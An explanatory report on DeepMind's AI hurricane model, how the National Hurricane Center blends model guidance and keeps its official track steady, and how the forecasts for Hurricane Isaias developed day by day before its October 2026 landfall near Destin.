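*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes an AI model as one that finds patterns in thousands of past storms and in atmospheric data. The past storms contribute little to the track forecast. Alet and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the storm records, using the same tracking program on both. The records improved track forecasts slightly at lead times of 5.25 to 7 days and made no significant difference at shorter ones. Isaias made landfall just over three days after its first advisory, so DeepMind's more easterly track probably came from what the network had learned about weather in general. If so, the model didn't need a past storm much like Isaias, as long as its training data included similar steering winds.

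The storm records matter much more for forecasts of strength. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria et al., 2024) tested four earlier AI models on Northern Hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. The models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity errors were larger than those of even the simplest forecasts, which use only past averages and the storm's current state. Like GEFS, these AI models use a grid too coarse to represent a hurricane's peak winds.

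DeepMind's cyclone model avoids this by making peak wind a separate output, trained on recorded storms. It can therefore forecast 120 mph for a storm whose gridded winds are much weaker. Using the same network, Alet and colleagues got consistently lower intensity errors when they took a storm's strength from this output than when they estimated it from the gridded weather. How the network infers so much from such blurred storms is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which also reports that a smaller version of the model does well even on a 111 km grid.

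### The versions running in October 2026

The system makes 16 forecasts with each of the four networks and keeps 50 of the 64 as the operational ensemble. In the National Hurricane Center's model list, GDMN is the mean of these 50 forecasts, and GDMI is the "early" version of that mean, shifted to match the storm's latest observed position.

GDMI needs shifting because the network can't start until ECMWF has finished estimating the state of the atmosphere. The 15-day forecast itself takes only about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. In their tests, Alet and colleagues assumed that forecasters would use a DeepMind run that was six hours old.

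The 1,000-member ensemble was new in 2026. It consists of the original 64 forecasts plus 960 more from the same four networks, minus 24 that are dropped. The extra members help capture unlikely outcomes, such as a sudden burst of strengthening, but should barely move the average track. If the members were typically 100 km from their mean in a given direction, averaging only 50 of them would add an error of about 14 km, too small to matter in a comparison between models.

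Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, describes WeatherNext 3 as DeepMind's newest system, an experimental ensemble of 64 members. These members are different from the 64 forecasts from which the operational system selects its 50. DeepMind lists an intermediate update, WeatherNext 2, which it put into operation in October 2025. For Isaias, the choice of version hardly matters because all the current ones had nearly the same track scores.

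### The test on the storms of 2023 and 2024

The *Nature* paper tests the model on the cyclones of 2023 and 2024. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the DeepMind ensemble mean had a smaller track error than the ECMWF ensemble mean at every lead time. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind just changed hurricane forecasting forever with new AI model* reported that in DeepMind's internal evaluation, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than the ECMWF ensemble's.

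DeepMind also says that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Alet and colleagues put the gain more exactly at 27 hours over the ECMWF ensemble, measured where the track error reaches 300 km. The ECMWF ensemble took about a decade to gain 22 hours by the same measure. An extra day would have helped a lot during a storm as brief as Isaias, but the 27-hour gain is an average, and individual storms can differ from it.

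The test follows the Hurricane Center's scoring rules, comparing the models on the same cases and only at times when the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone. It uses adjusted runs from six hours earlier for both ensembles, which favours ECMWF because its ensemble normally reaches forecasters with a twelve-hour delay. The observed positions come from the storm records rather than ECMWF's analyses, so DeepMind's model doesn't score better merely for resembling the data it was trained on.

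One comparison of global models in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific has 720 forecasts at one day, 390 at three days and only 103 at five. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share an error, so 103 forecasts contain much less information than forecasts of 103 separate storms would. Alet and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole storms when they tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

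Another weakness, which a referee pointed out, is that scoring only the storms that every model predicted can overrate a model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts. The authors acknowledge that their comparison with HAFS sets an ensemble mean against a single forecast, which favors the mean because averaging reduces error. Neither problem much weakens the result against the ECMWF ensemble for a storm like Isaias, because both systems predicted the storm and both can supply a mean.

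Four people from the Hurricane Center, including Cangialosi and Wallace Hogsett, helped write the *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, a former branch chief there. Franklin now compiles the season's running scores, and Hogsett's company, HurriLab, scored the forecasts for Isaias. Anyone can check their calculations against the published forecasts, but tests by people who didn't work on the model are still useful. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, by the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA. DeepMind's functional generative network had better location scores than IFS ENS for 90% of the storms they evaluated from 2025, but problems remained with intensity and the spread of the ensemble.

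### How much of the forecast is still physics

DeepMind's model can't turn observations into a starting state, so readings from the dropsondes that aircraft released into Isaias could improve its simulated weather only through ECMWF's 4D-Var analysis. The tracking program and the GDMI adjustment use the storm's reported position, but they don't change the simulated winds around it.

Much of the training data also comes from a physics-based model. The network was trained on ERA5, and where observations are scarce, as they often are over the sea, ERA5 consists largely of values that ECMWF's model calculated from observations elsewhere.

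DeepMind's model can beat the model that supplied its training data, probably because it trains on analyses rather than on ECMWF's five-day forecasts. Each analysis includes new observations that bring the estimate closer to the real atmosphere, so a sequence of analyses follows the real weather much more closely than a five-day forecast does. By learning to predict the next analysis, the network can avoid some errors that build up in the physics-based forecast. It can still learn errors in the analyses themselves, such as a storm that is too weak in all of them, except where the storm records supply a correction.

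Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited, through its training data, from the same advances that improved the ECMWF ensemble. Their "more than a decade" of progress therefore adds to ECMWF's work and could not have happened without it. The model also depends on ECMWF every day for its starting states, which an upgrade such as Cycle 50r1 can alter. The later training data come from several successive versions of the ECMWF model, which should make DeepMind's model less sensitive to such changes, though a large one could still cause problems.

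### The black-box objection

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on these models "makes us a little uncomfortable", because forecasters like to know why an answer is right. Lowry also complained that forecasters can't tell why the models succeed or fail. Neither doubts the model's accuracy, and in the same report Lowry calls it the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen. But if forecasters don't know why a model has been right, they may not recognise a storm that it will forecast badly.

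Forecasters can partly explain the network's storm tracks. It also forecasts winds and pressures around the storm, and DeepMind's public website, Weather Lab, now shows some of this global weather alongside the tracks. A forecaster can see where the model puts a ridge or a trough and check that against observations as they come in. This can explain why the model's storm turned when it did, but not why the network forecast that ridge. With GFS, a researcher can change the convection scheme, run the forecast again and see whether the storm's track changes, but the network has no separate part for convection to change.

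Some failures are also easy to diagnose because they occur outside the network. The first tracking program averaged storm values over neighbouring points, which blurred the forecasts of how far strong winds extended. DeepMind replaced it on 25 September 2025, and the errors in those forecasts fell sharply. A fault inside the network is harder to repair, as the unstable network showed. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that research on why the models give their answers was under way and might give a more complete picture in a few years.

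Verification, the scoring of past forecasts against what happened, can partly substitute for an explanation of how a model works. Several hundred scored forecasts are a better guide to how much weight a model deserves on average than a plausible explanation is. The physics-based models forecast a track too far west for Isaias even though their equations are well understood.

Verification can also show whether a model's probabilities are realistic. If it gives many places a 30% chance of being hit, about 30% of them should be hit. Alet and colleagues found DeepMind's track probabilities more reliable than the ECMWF ensemble's on this test, so a wide spread among the members is a useful warning of uncertainty when the forecast is issued. Physical realism can also be checked without examining the inside of the network. Chalumeau and colleagues studied how wind and pressure vary together in the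 forecast storms and concluded that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather.

But a good average doesn't show in advance which storms a model will forecast badly. In the outside test, DeepMind's method was outperformed on one storm in ten, and Alet and colleagues' maps show a few cases where their model was much worse than the ECMWF ensemble. Two seasons also contain few storms of any particular kind, such as sheared October hurricanes in the Gulf. Forecasters are relying on the network to generalise to conditions that are rare in the record, and in those conditions an explanation of the forecast would be much more useful than a slight improvement in the average error.

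Frequent updates make AI models harder to evaluate. Lowry told Meszaros that AI models get updates within months or even weeks, while physics-based models get them once a year at best. A new version has no record of live forecasts. Developers can run it on past storms with little computing power, but that test is fair only if those storms weren't used to train or design it.

Until someone can explain the network's forecasts, the most practical way to check them is to compare them with forecasts from a model that works differently. Hogsett notes that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, so disagreement between them is a sign that at least one has a problem. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and forecasters at the Hurricane Center still had to issue a track forecast while Isaias was in the southwestern Gulf.

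## The National Hurricane Center: a blend of models

When models disagree, the Hurricane Center's forecasters draw on several rather than following one. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that they "use that blend of the best models" because every storm poses different forecasting problems. On this view, even the model with the best record shouldn't decide the official forecast alone. Hogsett argued similarly in the National Weather Service interview that no model will ever be perfect, so experts who know each model's strengths and weaknesses have to interpret them all.

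To make this blend, computer programs average the models in several ways, and a forecaster decides how closely to follow each average.

### From guidance to an official track

While a storm is active, the Center starts a new forecast at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC and publishes it three hours later. Each forecast gives the storm's position and winds at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. The Center counts lead times from when it starts the forecast (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*), so a "12-hour" position is for nine hours after publication.

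Forecaster Philippe Papin began the National Hurricane Center discussion he wrote for Isaias early on 8 October with observations. Aircraft had located the centre several times, and these positions showed the storm moving roughly east-northeast (60 degrees) at 8 knots. The aircraft's radar had measured winds of up to 80 knots at a height of 500 metres, and an experimental method for converting these to surface winds supported an estimate of 70 knots (80 mph).

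Papin then worked out how the ridge and the trough would affect the storm's path, and found that the models had barely changed their forecasts in six hours. Papin kept the new track very close to the Center's previous forecast and continued to rely on DeepMind's ensemble mean (GDMI) and HCCA.

The discussion gives no numerical weight for either aid, so how much to rely on each was a matter of judgement. Papin also used judgement in forecasting the storm's strength, choosing a value toward the high end of the guidance partly because Isaias had been strengthening despite the wind shear, and the shear wasn't expected to increase much for another day.

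### TVCN and HCCA

HCCA is a consensus aid, which combines the forecasts of several models. The simplest kind is an average. The Center's main one for track is TVCN, whose Atlantic version appears in its reports as TVCA. The Center's model list of 1 June 2026 gives it six inputs: GDMI, the GEFS mean, the ECMWF model, the UK Met Office's global model, HAFS-A and COAMPS-TC, a US Navy hurricane model. When all six are available, each counts for one sixth.

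TVCN needs only two of its inputs to produce a forecast. If a model's forecast arrives late, TVCN averages the rest, so its track can shift even though no model's forecast has changed.

HCCA gives the models unequal weights based on their past performance and tries to remove their usual errors first. In simplified form, it calculates

HCCA position = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where xᵢ is the position that model i forecasts, bᵢ is that model's average past error at the same lead time, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If a model has usually put storms 30 km too far west at 48 hours, HCCA moves its 48-hour position 30 km east before averaging.

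### When averaging helps

Suppose six models forecast a storm's position two days ahead. The table shows their errors in kilometres for two made-up cases. Negative numbers mean the forecast was too far west, and positive numbers mean it was too far east.

| | Errors in both directions | Most errors to the west |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −120 | −190 |
| Model B | −70 | −160 |
| Model C | −20 | −150 |
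| Model D | +40 | −140 |
| Model E | +80 | −110 |
| Model F | +120 | +30 |
| Average size of the six errors | 75 | 130 |
| Error of the average position | +5 | −120 |

In the first case, the average position is almost perfect, although five of the six models missed by at least 40 km. In the second case, averaging hardly helps. The average is 120 km too far west, and Model F alone would have been much more accurate. Without Model F's forecast, the average would be 150 km too far west.

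HCCA's corrections could reduce the error in the second case, but only if the models had made similar errors before. If models A to E had typically been 60 km too far west, correcting for that would cut the average's error from 120 km to 70 km. If they had typically been 60 km too far east, the correction would increase the average's error to 170 km.

There is a general formula for this. Suppose n models each have a typical error σ and no consistent bias, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

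σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ)

If six models each have a typical error of 100 km and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average has a typical error of about 41 km. If the correlation is 0.5, this rises to about 76 km, and adding more models with the same typical error and correlation cannot bring it below about 71 km.

The Center's models are far from independent of one another. HCCA uses nine inputs for track, plus two statistical programs that forecast only intensity. Six of the nine are GFS itself, its ensemble mean, or regional models that take starting or boundary conditions from GFS. The same is true of three of TVCN's six inputs. An error in the GFS steering winds can therefore enter HCCA or TVCN through several inputs.

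Averaging still works well in an ordinary season. In 2025, TVCN's two-day forecasts had a smaller average error than those of any physics-based model in the comparison by Cangialosi and colleagues, though a larger one than GDMI's. Isaias was closer to the second case in the table, because the physics-based models Lowry described initially erred in the same direction.

### Whether HCCA included DeepMind's forecast

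GDMI and HCCA both influenced the official track for Isaias. If HCCA included GDMI as an input, a forecaster who relied on both would have counted DeepMind's forecast twice.

HCCA probably didn't include GDMI during Isaias. The Center's list of 1 June has GDMI among the inputs to TVCN but not among those to HCCA. According to *New Publication* (2026), a 17 April post from CIRA, a weather research institute at Colorado State University, DeepMind's results had prompted CIRA and the Center to start work on adding the model to both the simple averages and HCCA. By June they had evidently finished adding it to the simple averages. The Center could have changed HCCA later in the season, but the June list is the best evidence for what HCCA contained.

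On the morning of 7 October, the official track lay west of both GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). HCCA's position so far east is a little surprising if all its inputs were physics-based models, which generally lay to the west. Its weights and corrections could have moved it there, and so could an unlisted contribution from DeepMind's model.

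Even without that contribution, the two aids weren't fully independent. DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's analysis, and HCCA includes both the ECMWF model and its ensemble mean.

### From experiment to routine use

The Center began using DeepMind's model quickly, but tested it first. According to Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, Google allowed trial runs on past storms before the 2025 season, and the results were good enough for the Center to consider the model's forecasts alongside many others. A research agreement between NOAA and Google also put the Center's forecasters and developers in direct contact with DeepMind's scientists, so they could evaluate new versions quickly and send back comments.

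Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust. The Center and its partners checked the AI models before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began to treat the models as guidance during the 2025 season, as they gained experience. The Center tried AI models from NOAA and ECMWF that year as well as DeepMind's. Cangialosi and colleagues count 2025 as the first season with AI models in real-time operations, but add that some of the models' forecasts didn't reliably arrive on time. GDMI was missing for the first two Atlantic storms.

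When asked for an example of the AI models' success, Hogsett named Hurricane Melissa in 2025. The models identified its likely track and intensity very early. Hogsett also said that the traditional models did better in other cases and that the Center doesn't like to judge a tool by one storm.

Hogsett said the Center was ready to begin adding the AI models to its forecasting tools for 2026. Its June list includes seven of them, and GDMI also contributes to the Center's averages for intensity and storm size. Forecasters were using it routinely by August. In one discussion of Iselle, a storm in the eastern Pacific, the Center moved its track to lie between HCCA and DeepMind's mean. In another, it kept the track close to the previous one, which was also very near both aids.

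So by the time of Isaias, the choice was no longer whether to use DeepMind's model, but how much weight to give it.

### The case for a steady forecast

The Center also tries to keep its forecast from jumping. Models can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, so forecasters prefer to wait for evidence that a shift is a real trend before following it fully, a practice they call continuity. Lowry explained in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that they do this because people make costly decisions based on each forecast, including whether to evacuate large areas. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to make those decisions easier.

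The National Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or a dangerous storm surge to arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. If the forecast landfall moved from Louisiana to Florida and back within a day, officials in both states could start an evacuation, stop it and have to start again with less time left.

A simple rule shows what gradual change does. Suppose that in each cycle a forecaster moves the official track a fraction α of the way toward the new guidance:

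new track = old track + α (guidance − old track)

If α is one half and the guidance jumps back and forth by 200 km every six hours, the official track soon swings by only 67 km each time. But if the guidance moves 200 km once and the move is correct, the official track is still off by 100 km in the first forecast after the move, 50 km in the second and 25 km in the third. Forecasters don't follow a fixed rule like this, but any method that damps false jumps will also delay the response to some real ones.

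The Center's past record suggests that holding back has made its forecasts only modestly less accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the errors and consistency of forecasts made four and five days ahead for Atlantic storms from 2023 to 2025. The official forecast was more accurate and steadier than GFS, the ECMWF model, the UK model and HCCA. It was about as accurate as TVCN, and steadier. But the comparison doesn't include GDMI, and holding back from that model's forecasts has since reduced the Center's accuracy the most.

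### Hurricane Lowell

Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026, was a useful test because the most accurate model's forecasts also changed a lot from one run to the next. In the last three days before the storm's closest approach, the forecast track shifted well to the east, which put the two islands at risk of a direct hit.

Through 8 September, DeepMind's model had substantially lower track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including the official forecast. But its early forecasts shifted erratically before settling on the eastward trend, while the Center moved its track east more gradually. Franklin, who helped write the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's model, plotted successive forecasts of where Lowell would be at its closest approach, beginning five days ahead. He judged that the official forecast had converged on the correct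 track faster and had been more consistent in its timing.

The model with the smallest errors could also be slower to home in because the errors are averages over the storm's forecasts, whereas Franklin's plot follows the forecasts for one moment. Average errors also don't show how much the predicted position jumps between updates. If four successive forecasts for the same moment are 40 km too far west, 40 km too far east, 40 km west and 40 km east, the average error is 40 km, but the position moves 80 km with every update. Forecasts that are 80, 70, 60 and 50 km too far west have a larger average error, 65 km, but move only 10 km at a time.

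Lowell also shows that averaging 50 members doesn't guarantee a steady forecast. One possible reason is that all of DeepMind's members start from the same ECMWF analysis, so a change in that analysis can move the whole ensemble.

### The cost of blending and gradual change

Brennan's best evidence from Isaias is that the Center's blended forecast beat DeepMind's model on intensity, though the model did best on track. Brennan also argues that forecasters provide continuity and translate a forecast into the hazards people will face, which is what the public most needs to know. This is a good argument for having forecasters, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should give to less accurate models when the main question is where a storm will go.

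A less accurate model can be worth including in a blend, but often not at equal weight. Suppose one model has a typical error of 40 km and another 80 km, and their errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. Their plain average has a typical error of about 45 km, which is worse than using the better model alone. Weights of 80% and 20% reduce it to about 36 km. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight for the weaker model is zero. The case for a blend therefore depends largely on Hogsett's point that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors. That is a reason to keep the physics-based models, but not to give them five sixths of the weight, as TVCN does when all its inputs are available.

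Changing the forecast gradually also adds delay. In September 2024, most models suddenly shifted their tracks for Isaac, an Atlantic storm, toward the pole. The National Hurricane Center moved its track beyond day three only part of the way, saying it wanted to avoid too large a change. This left the official track well east of all the guidance, and the forecaster warned that more large changes might be needed. Waiting is reasonable when a storm is many days from land, but in a storm as brief as Isaias, waiting three forecast cycles would use up almost a quarter of the time between the first advisory and landfall.

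Forecasters don't know in advance which shifts in a model's track are correct. A forecaster who had followed every early jump in DeepMind's track for Lowell would have issued contradictory forecasts for Hawaii. The best reason to change a forecast quickly is independent evidence for the shift, such as aircraft data or a similar change in a model that works differently. Consistency with earlier forecasts is a weak reason to stay far from a model's track if that model has a much better record and has held its position for several runs.

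The Center can also act on a possible shift before fully moving its official track. On 7 October, according to EconoTimes, it issued coastal watches for Isaias because of the faster, stronger forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance, even though its own track was still west of GDMI. However, the Center sets the width of the forecast cone, which shows where a storm's centre may go, so that two thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years would fall inside. The cone is therefore just as wide when the models agree as when they disagree.

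## The forecasts day by day, and why they differed

The models' forecasts for Isaias differed before it became a depression. On Monday, 5 October, *WeatherTiger's Invest 92L Forecast Discussion for October 5th (PM)* (Truchelut, 2026) compared where the 06 UTC ensembles from DeepMind and ECMWF placed the storm early on Saturday. The storm was stronger and faster in DeepMind's ensemble than in ECMWF's. By Friday morning, the forecast had settled on the western Florida Panhandle.

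The forecasts published at the time support only part of the simpler story that has circulated since landfall, in which DeepMind's model was right from the start and picked out Destin.

### Monday and Tuesday: a split over speed and strength

Truchelut wrote that late in the previous week the AI models had become less likely to forecast a storm at all, but that they then led the shift toward a stronger one over the next couple of days. The physics-based models also differed from one another. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Eyes on the Gulf for Potential Tropical Development* that GFS forecast the storm to form around Thursday near the Yucatán Peninsula and to be a little stronger than the ECMWF model predicted.

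Hernandez thought it far too early to forecast an exact track. Truchelut advised people from Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle to watch for the storm between Friday and Sunday. The Hurricane Center had no track forecast yet, only a probability that a cyclone would form within a week. That probability rose from 70% in the morning to 80% by late afternoon, according to *It only takes one* (The Eyewall, 2026).

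The National Hurricane Center issued its first track forecast at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday. It showed the depression passing north of the Yucatán on Thursday, turning northeast by Friday and approaching the northern Gulf Coast that day. The next forecast, six hours later, predicted winds of 85 mph on Thursday, 100 mph on Friday and only 35 mph on Saturday, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Depression Nine* (2026), which republishes the Center's forecasts. Such a large drop implies that the Center expected the storm to be well inland by Saturday.

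The official forecast's timing was close to that of the faster models from the beginning, though its first range of possible landfall locations ran from New Orleans to Panama City Beach. The physics-based ensembles that Lowry later described as at least a day late would have brought Isaias ashore on Saturday evening or later.

DeepMind's 12 UTC run on Tuesday had the storm heading for the "central Gulf Coast" (Lanza, 2026, *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast*). The run gave about a 90% chance of a hurricane and a 45% chance of a major one. In the larger, 1,000-member ensemble, 55% of members peaked at major-hurricane strength, but only 22% were still that strong at landfall. Lanza focused on the coast from Biloxi, Mississippi, to Destin.

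### Wednesday: the official track moves east

At 10 a.m. Central (11 a.m. Eastern) on Wednesday, the Center moved its track east, though not as far east as the GDMI or HCCA tracks, according to EconoTimes. Forecasts of a stronger, faster storm farther east also led the Center to issue its first coastal watches.

The table shows how the alerts changed. It draws on the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026), the Center's discussion from early Thursday, and *Hurricane Isaias Hits Northwest Florida*, a blog post written just after landfall. A dash means none of these sources gives the limits of that alert at that hour.

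| Central time | Hurricane | Storm surge | Tropical storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 6 Oct, 4 p.m. | None | None | None |
| Wed 7 Oct, 10 a.m. | Watch: Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida | Watch: mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, Florida | Watch: Jefferson–Plaquemines parish line, Louisiana, to Bay St. Louis; Indian Pass to Aucilla River, Florida |
| Thu 8 Oct, 4 a.m. | Warning: Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay–Gulf county line, Florida | Warning: mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, Florida | — |
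| Fri 9 Oct, 10 p.m. | Warning: Mississippi–Alabama border to the Bay–Gulf county line | — | Warning: Bay–Gulf county line to Aucilla River |

In these bulletins, the Center never put southeastern Louisiana under a hurricane watch. It included part of the area in its tropical storm and storm surge watches, but by Wednesday morning it evidently considered hurricane winds there unlikely. Over the next two and a half days, the hurricane alert narrowed mainly on the side that the physics-based models had favoured, as its western end moved about 90 km east and its eastern end barely moved.

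The faster forecasts probably also led to earlier alerts. The Center issued watches 58 and a half hours before landfall. With a forecast that was a day slower, it could have waited until Thursday morning under its usual 48-hour rule. Instead, it was already issuing warnings by 10 p.m. on Wednesday.

The official forecast at 4 p.m. on Wednesday was for landfall late on Friday or early on Saturday, according to *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east* (Lucey, 2026). That evening, *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle* (Lanza, 2026) reported that the specialised hurricane models favoured landfall between Biloxi and Destin, while DeepMind's model favoured landfall between Mobile Bay and Panama City. Both ranges included the coast from Mobile Bay to Destin, in Alabama and the western Panhandle.

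The forecasts of strength were also closer than the terms "strong" and "weak" suggest. Most of the hurricane models forecast that Isaias would peak at Category 1 or 2. The chance of a major hurricane at peak had risen to about 75% in DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble, but was only 50 to 60% in the 50-member operational ensemble.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. If the true figure were 75%, a random set of 50 members would give a figure within 12 percentage points of that about 95% of the time. Lanza doesn't give the run times, so the two figures may come from different runs. Either way, the often-quoted 75% was the highest of DeepMind's figures that evening.

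It also described the storm's peak at sea. At landfall, about 25% of the 1,000 members had a major hurricane and roughly half had a Category 1 hurricane or a tropical storm. That leaves about a quarter with a Category 2 hurricane, which was Isaias's strength when it reached Destin. The ensemble correctly predicted that Isaias would probably weaken before landfall, but its members ranged widely in strength.

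### Thursday and Friday: the forecasts settle

At 4 a.m. on Thursday, the physics-based models were still west of the AI models, and the National Hurricane Center reported that neither group had changed much since the previous forecast. The official forecast put the centre at 28.4 N, 87.6 W at 1 p.m. on Friday and at 31.0 N, 87.6 W twelve hours later. A straight line between those points crosses the coast near Orange Beach, Alabama, about five miles west of the Florida border, around 9:30 p.m. on Friday.

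The Center forecast a peak of 110 mph early on Friday, 1 mph below the threshold for a major hurricane and close to the GDMI and HCCA forecasts. Forecasting was difficult partly because the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the centre, kept forming and breaking up. *Isaias heads for a landfall Friday night* (The Eyewall, 2026) reported that by Thursday evening, landfall was expected between Mobile and Fort Walton Beach, which is just west of Destin.

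On Friday morning, Lanza (2026), in *Isaias, now a major hurricane, will approach the western Florida Panhandle tonight*, described the track forecast as basically unchanged. DeepMind's model predicted landfall that night between Gulf Shores, Alabama, and Destin. The Center had raised its forecast of peak storm surge from 5–7 feet to 6–9 feet from the Alabama border to just east of Destin, and lowered it slightly for Mobile Bay and the Alabama coast, so the expected danger was still shifting east.

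The main uncertainty by then was strength. Lowry reported that DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble kept Isaias at or near its peak until the last few hours before landfall. HAFS-B, a high-resolution, physics-based regional model, forecast that its winds would reach 140 mph early that afternoon, well into Category 4. The estimated winds were 120 mph that morning and 115 mph late in the afternoon. HAFS-B therefore overestimated the storm on the last day, so the physics-based models didn't all underestimate it.

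At about 4 p.m., the centre was about 90 miles south of the Panhandle. Lanza (2026), in *Isaias clinging to major hurricane intensity approaching the Gulf Coast*, projected the storm's motion forward and expected landfall very near Destin or Fort Walton Beach at about 8 p.m. Central. Isaias came ashore near Destin half an hour later than forecast.

### The forecasts side by side

The table collects the forecasts from these accounts, with all times in Central. It has a column for regional hurricane models because they are the only physics-based models for which the accounts give a dated landfall range. A dash marks a forecast, or part of one, that is missing from all the accounts.

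| Day | GFS | ECMWF model | DeepMind model | Regional hurricane models | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 Oct | Place: —. Time: —. Somewhat stronger than the ECMWF model's storm | 06 UTC run. Place: —. Slower and weaker than DeepMind's storm | 06 UTC run. Place: —. Faster and stronger than ECMWF's storm | — | No track forecast yet |
| Tue 6 Oct | — | — | 12 UTC run. Central Gulf Coast, Friday night or Saturday. 45% chance of a major hurricane | — | New Orleans to Panama City Beach. Near the coast on Friday. 100 mph on Friday |
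| Wed 7 Oct | — | — | Mobile Bay to Panama City, Friday evening. 50–60% chance of a major hurricane at peak (75% in the 1,000-member ensemble) | Biloxi to Destin. Time: —. Mostly Category 1 or 2 at peak | West of GDMI and HCCA. Late Friday or early Saturday. Strength: — |
| Thu 8 Oct | West of the AI models. Time: —. Strength: — | West of the AI models. Time: —. Strength: — | East of the physics-based models. Time: —. Peak close to the official forecast | West of the AI models. Time: —. Strength: — | Near Orange Beach, Alabama, about 9:30 p.m. Friday. Peak of 110 mph |
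| Fri 9 Oct | — | — | Gulf Shores to Destin, that night. Near peak strength until the last few hours | Place: —. Time: that night. 140 mph at peak (HAFS-B) | Western Florida Panhandle, that night. Strength: — |

Thursday's entries for GFS, the ECMWF model and the regional models come from the Center's description of the physics-based models as a group, so an individual model could have been an exception.

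### Was DeepMind's model right from the start?

Meszaros reported that DeepMind's model predicted "right out of the gate" that the hurricane would hit the western Florida Panhandle. This is a fair summary of its forecasts of speed and strength, since Monday's 06 UTC ensemble, nearly five days before landfall, already showed a faster, stronger storm than ECMWF's. Lowry reported that about three days before landfall, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

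The evidence about the forecast landfall location is weaker. Lowry wrote a week after landfall that the AI models had leaned toward coastal Alabama or the Panhandle, a wider area than the western Panhandle. On Tuesday, Lanza said only that DeepMind's track headed for the central Gulf Coast. That afternoon, the Center's first advisory used almost the same phrase for the whole area from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle. Lanza's description is therefore consistent with landfall at Destin but doesn't single out the Panhandle.

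Among these dated forecasts, the first with most of DeepMind's landfall range in the Panhandle is from Wednesday evening, about 50 hours before landfall, which was still early enough to be very useful. The mean track may have reached the Panhandle in earlier runs, but the descriptions from Monday and Tuesday are too general to show whether it did.

The claim that the model predicted landfall at Destin is harder to defend. None of the dated accounts gives the point where GDMI, the model's mean track, crossed the coast, so they don't show when it first came ashore near Destin. The midpoints of DeepMind's landfall ranges give a rough estimate of where it crossed. Wednesday's range was about 220 km wide, with a midpoint near Navarre, Florida, about 35 km west of Destin. Friday's was about 115 km wide, with a midpoint near Pensacola Beach, about 60 km west of Destin.

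The range narrowed by half, but its midpoint didn't get closer to Destin, which was at the range's eastern end on the last morning. The difference between 35 and 60 km isn't meaningful, because these are Lanza's approximate descriptions of maps and a midpoint isn't an ensemble mean. But the descriptions show that the forecast was for a stretch of coast that included Destin, not just Destin. This is compatible with Lowry's statement that DeepMind came closest to the actual landfall point, because Lowry was comparing it with other models.

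The physics-based models' move east is also hard to date. Meszaros says they first favoured southeastern Louisiana, and Lowry says somewhere near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, but both accounts come from after the storm. By Wednesday evening, the regional hurricane models' range was centred near Gulf Shores, about 80 km west of the centre of DeepMind's range, so if the regional models had ever pointed to Louisiana, they had moved most of the way east by then. The dated accounts don't show when, or how far, the GFS and ECMWF landfall forecasts moved.

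### The winds that turned Isaias north

The disagreement between the models wasn't caused by a weather system that appeared in one group's forecasts but not the other's. Truchelut had already said on Monday that the winds steering the storm would be weak at first, and that a strengthening ridge east of Florida and a trough dipping into the Southern Plains would then start to pull it north by Friday. On Thursday, Papin gave much the same explanation for the Center, adding that a disturbance from the Rocky Mountains would sharpen the trough over east Texas.

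In the Northern Hemisphere, air circulates clockwise around a ridge of high pressure and counterclockwise around a trough, so the wind blows from the south on the western side of a ridge and the eastern side of a trough. Isaias was heading into the gap between the two, where both would push it north.

Every forecast that brought the storm to the northern Gulf Coast had to include this turn in some form, but how far east Isaias would drift before turning was uncertain. Between the first advisory and Friday morning, it moved 8 degrees of longitude east, from 95.6 W to 87.6 W, and then another 1.1 degrees before landfall at 86.5 W.

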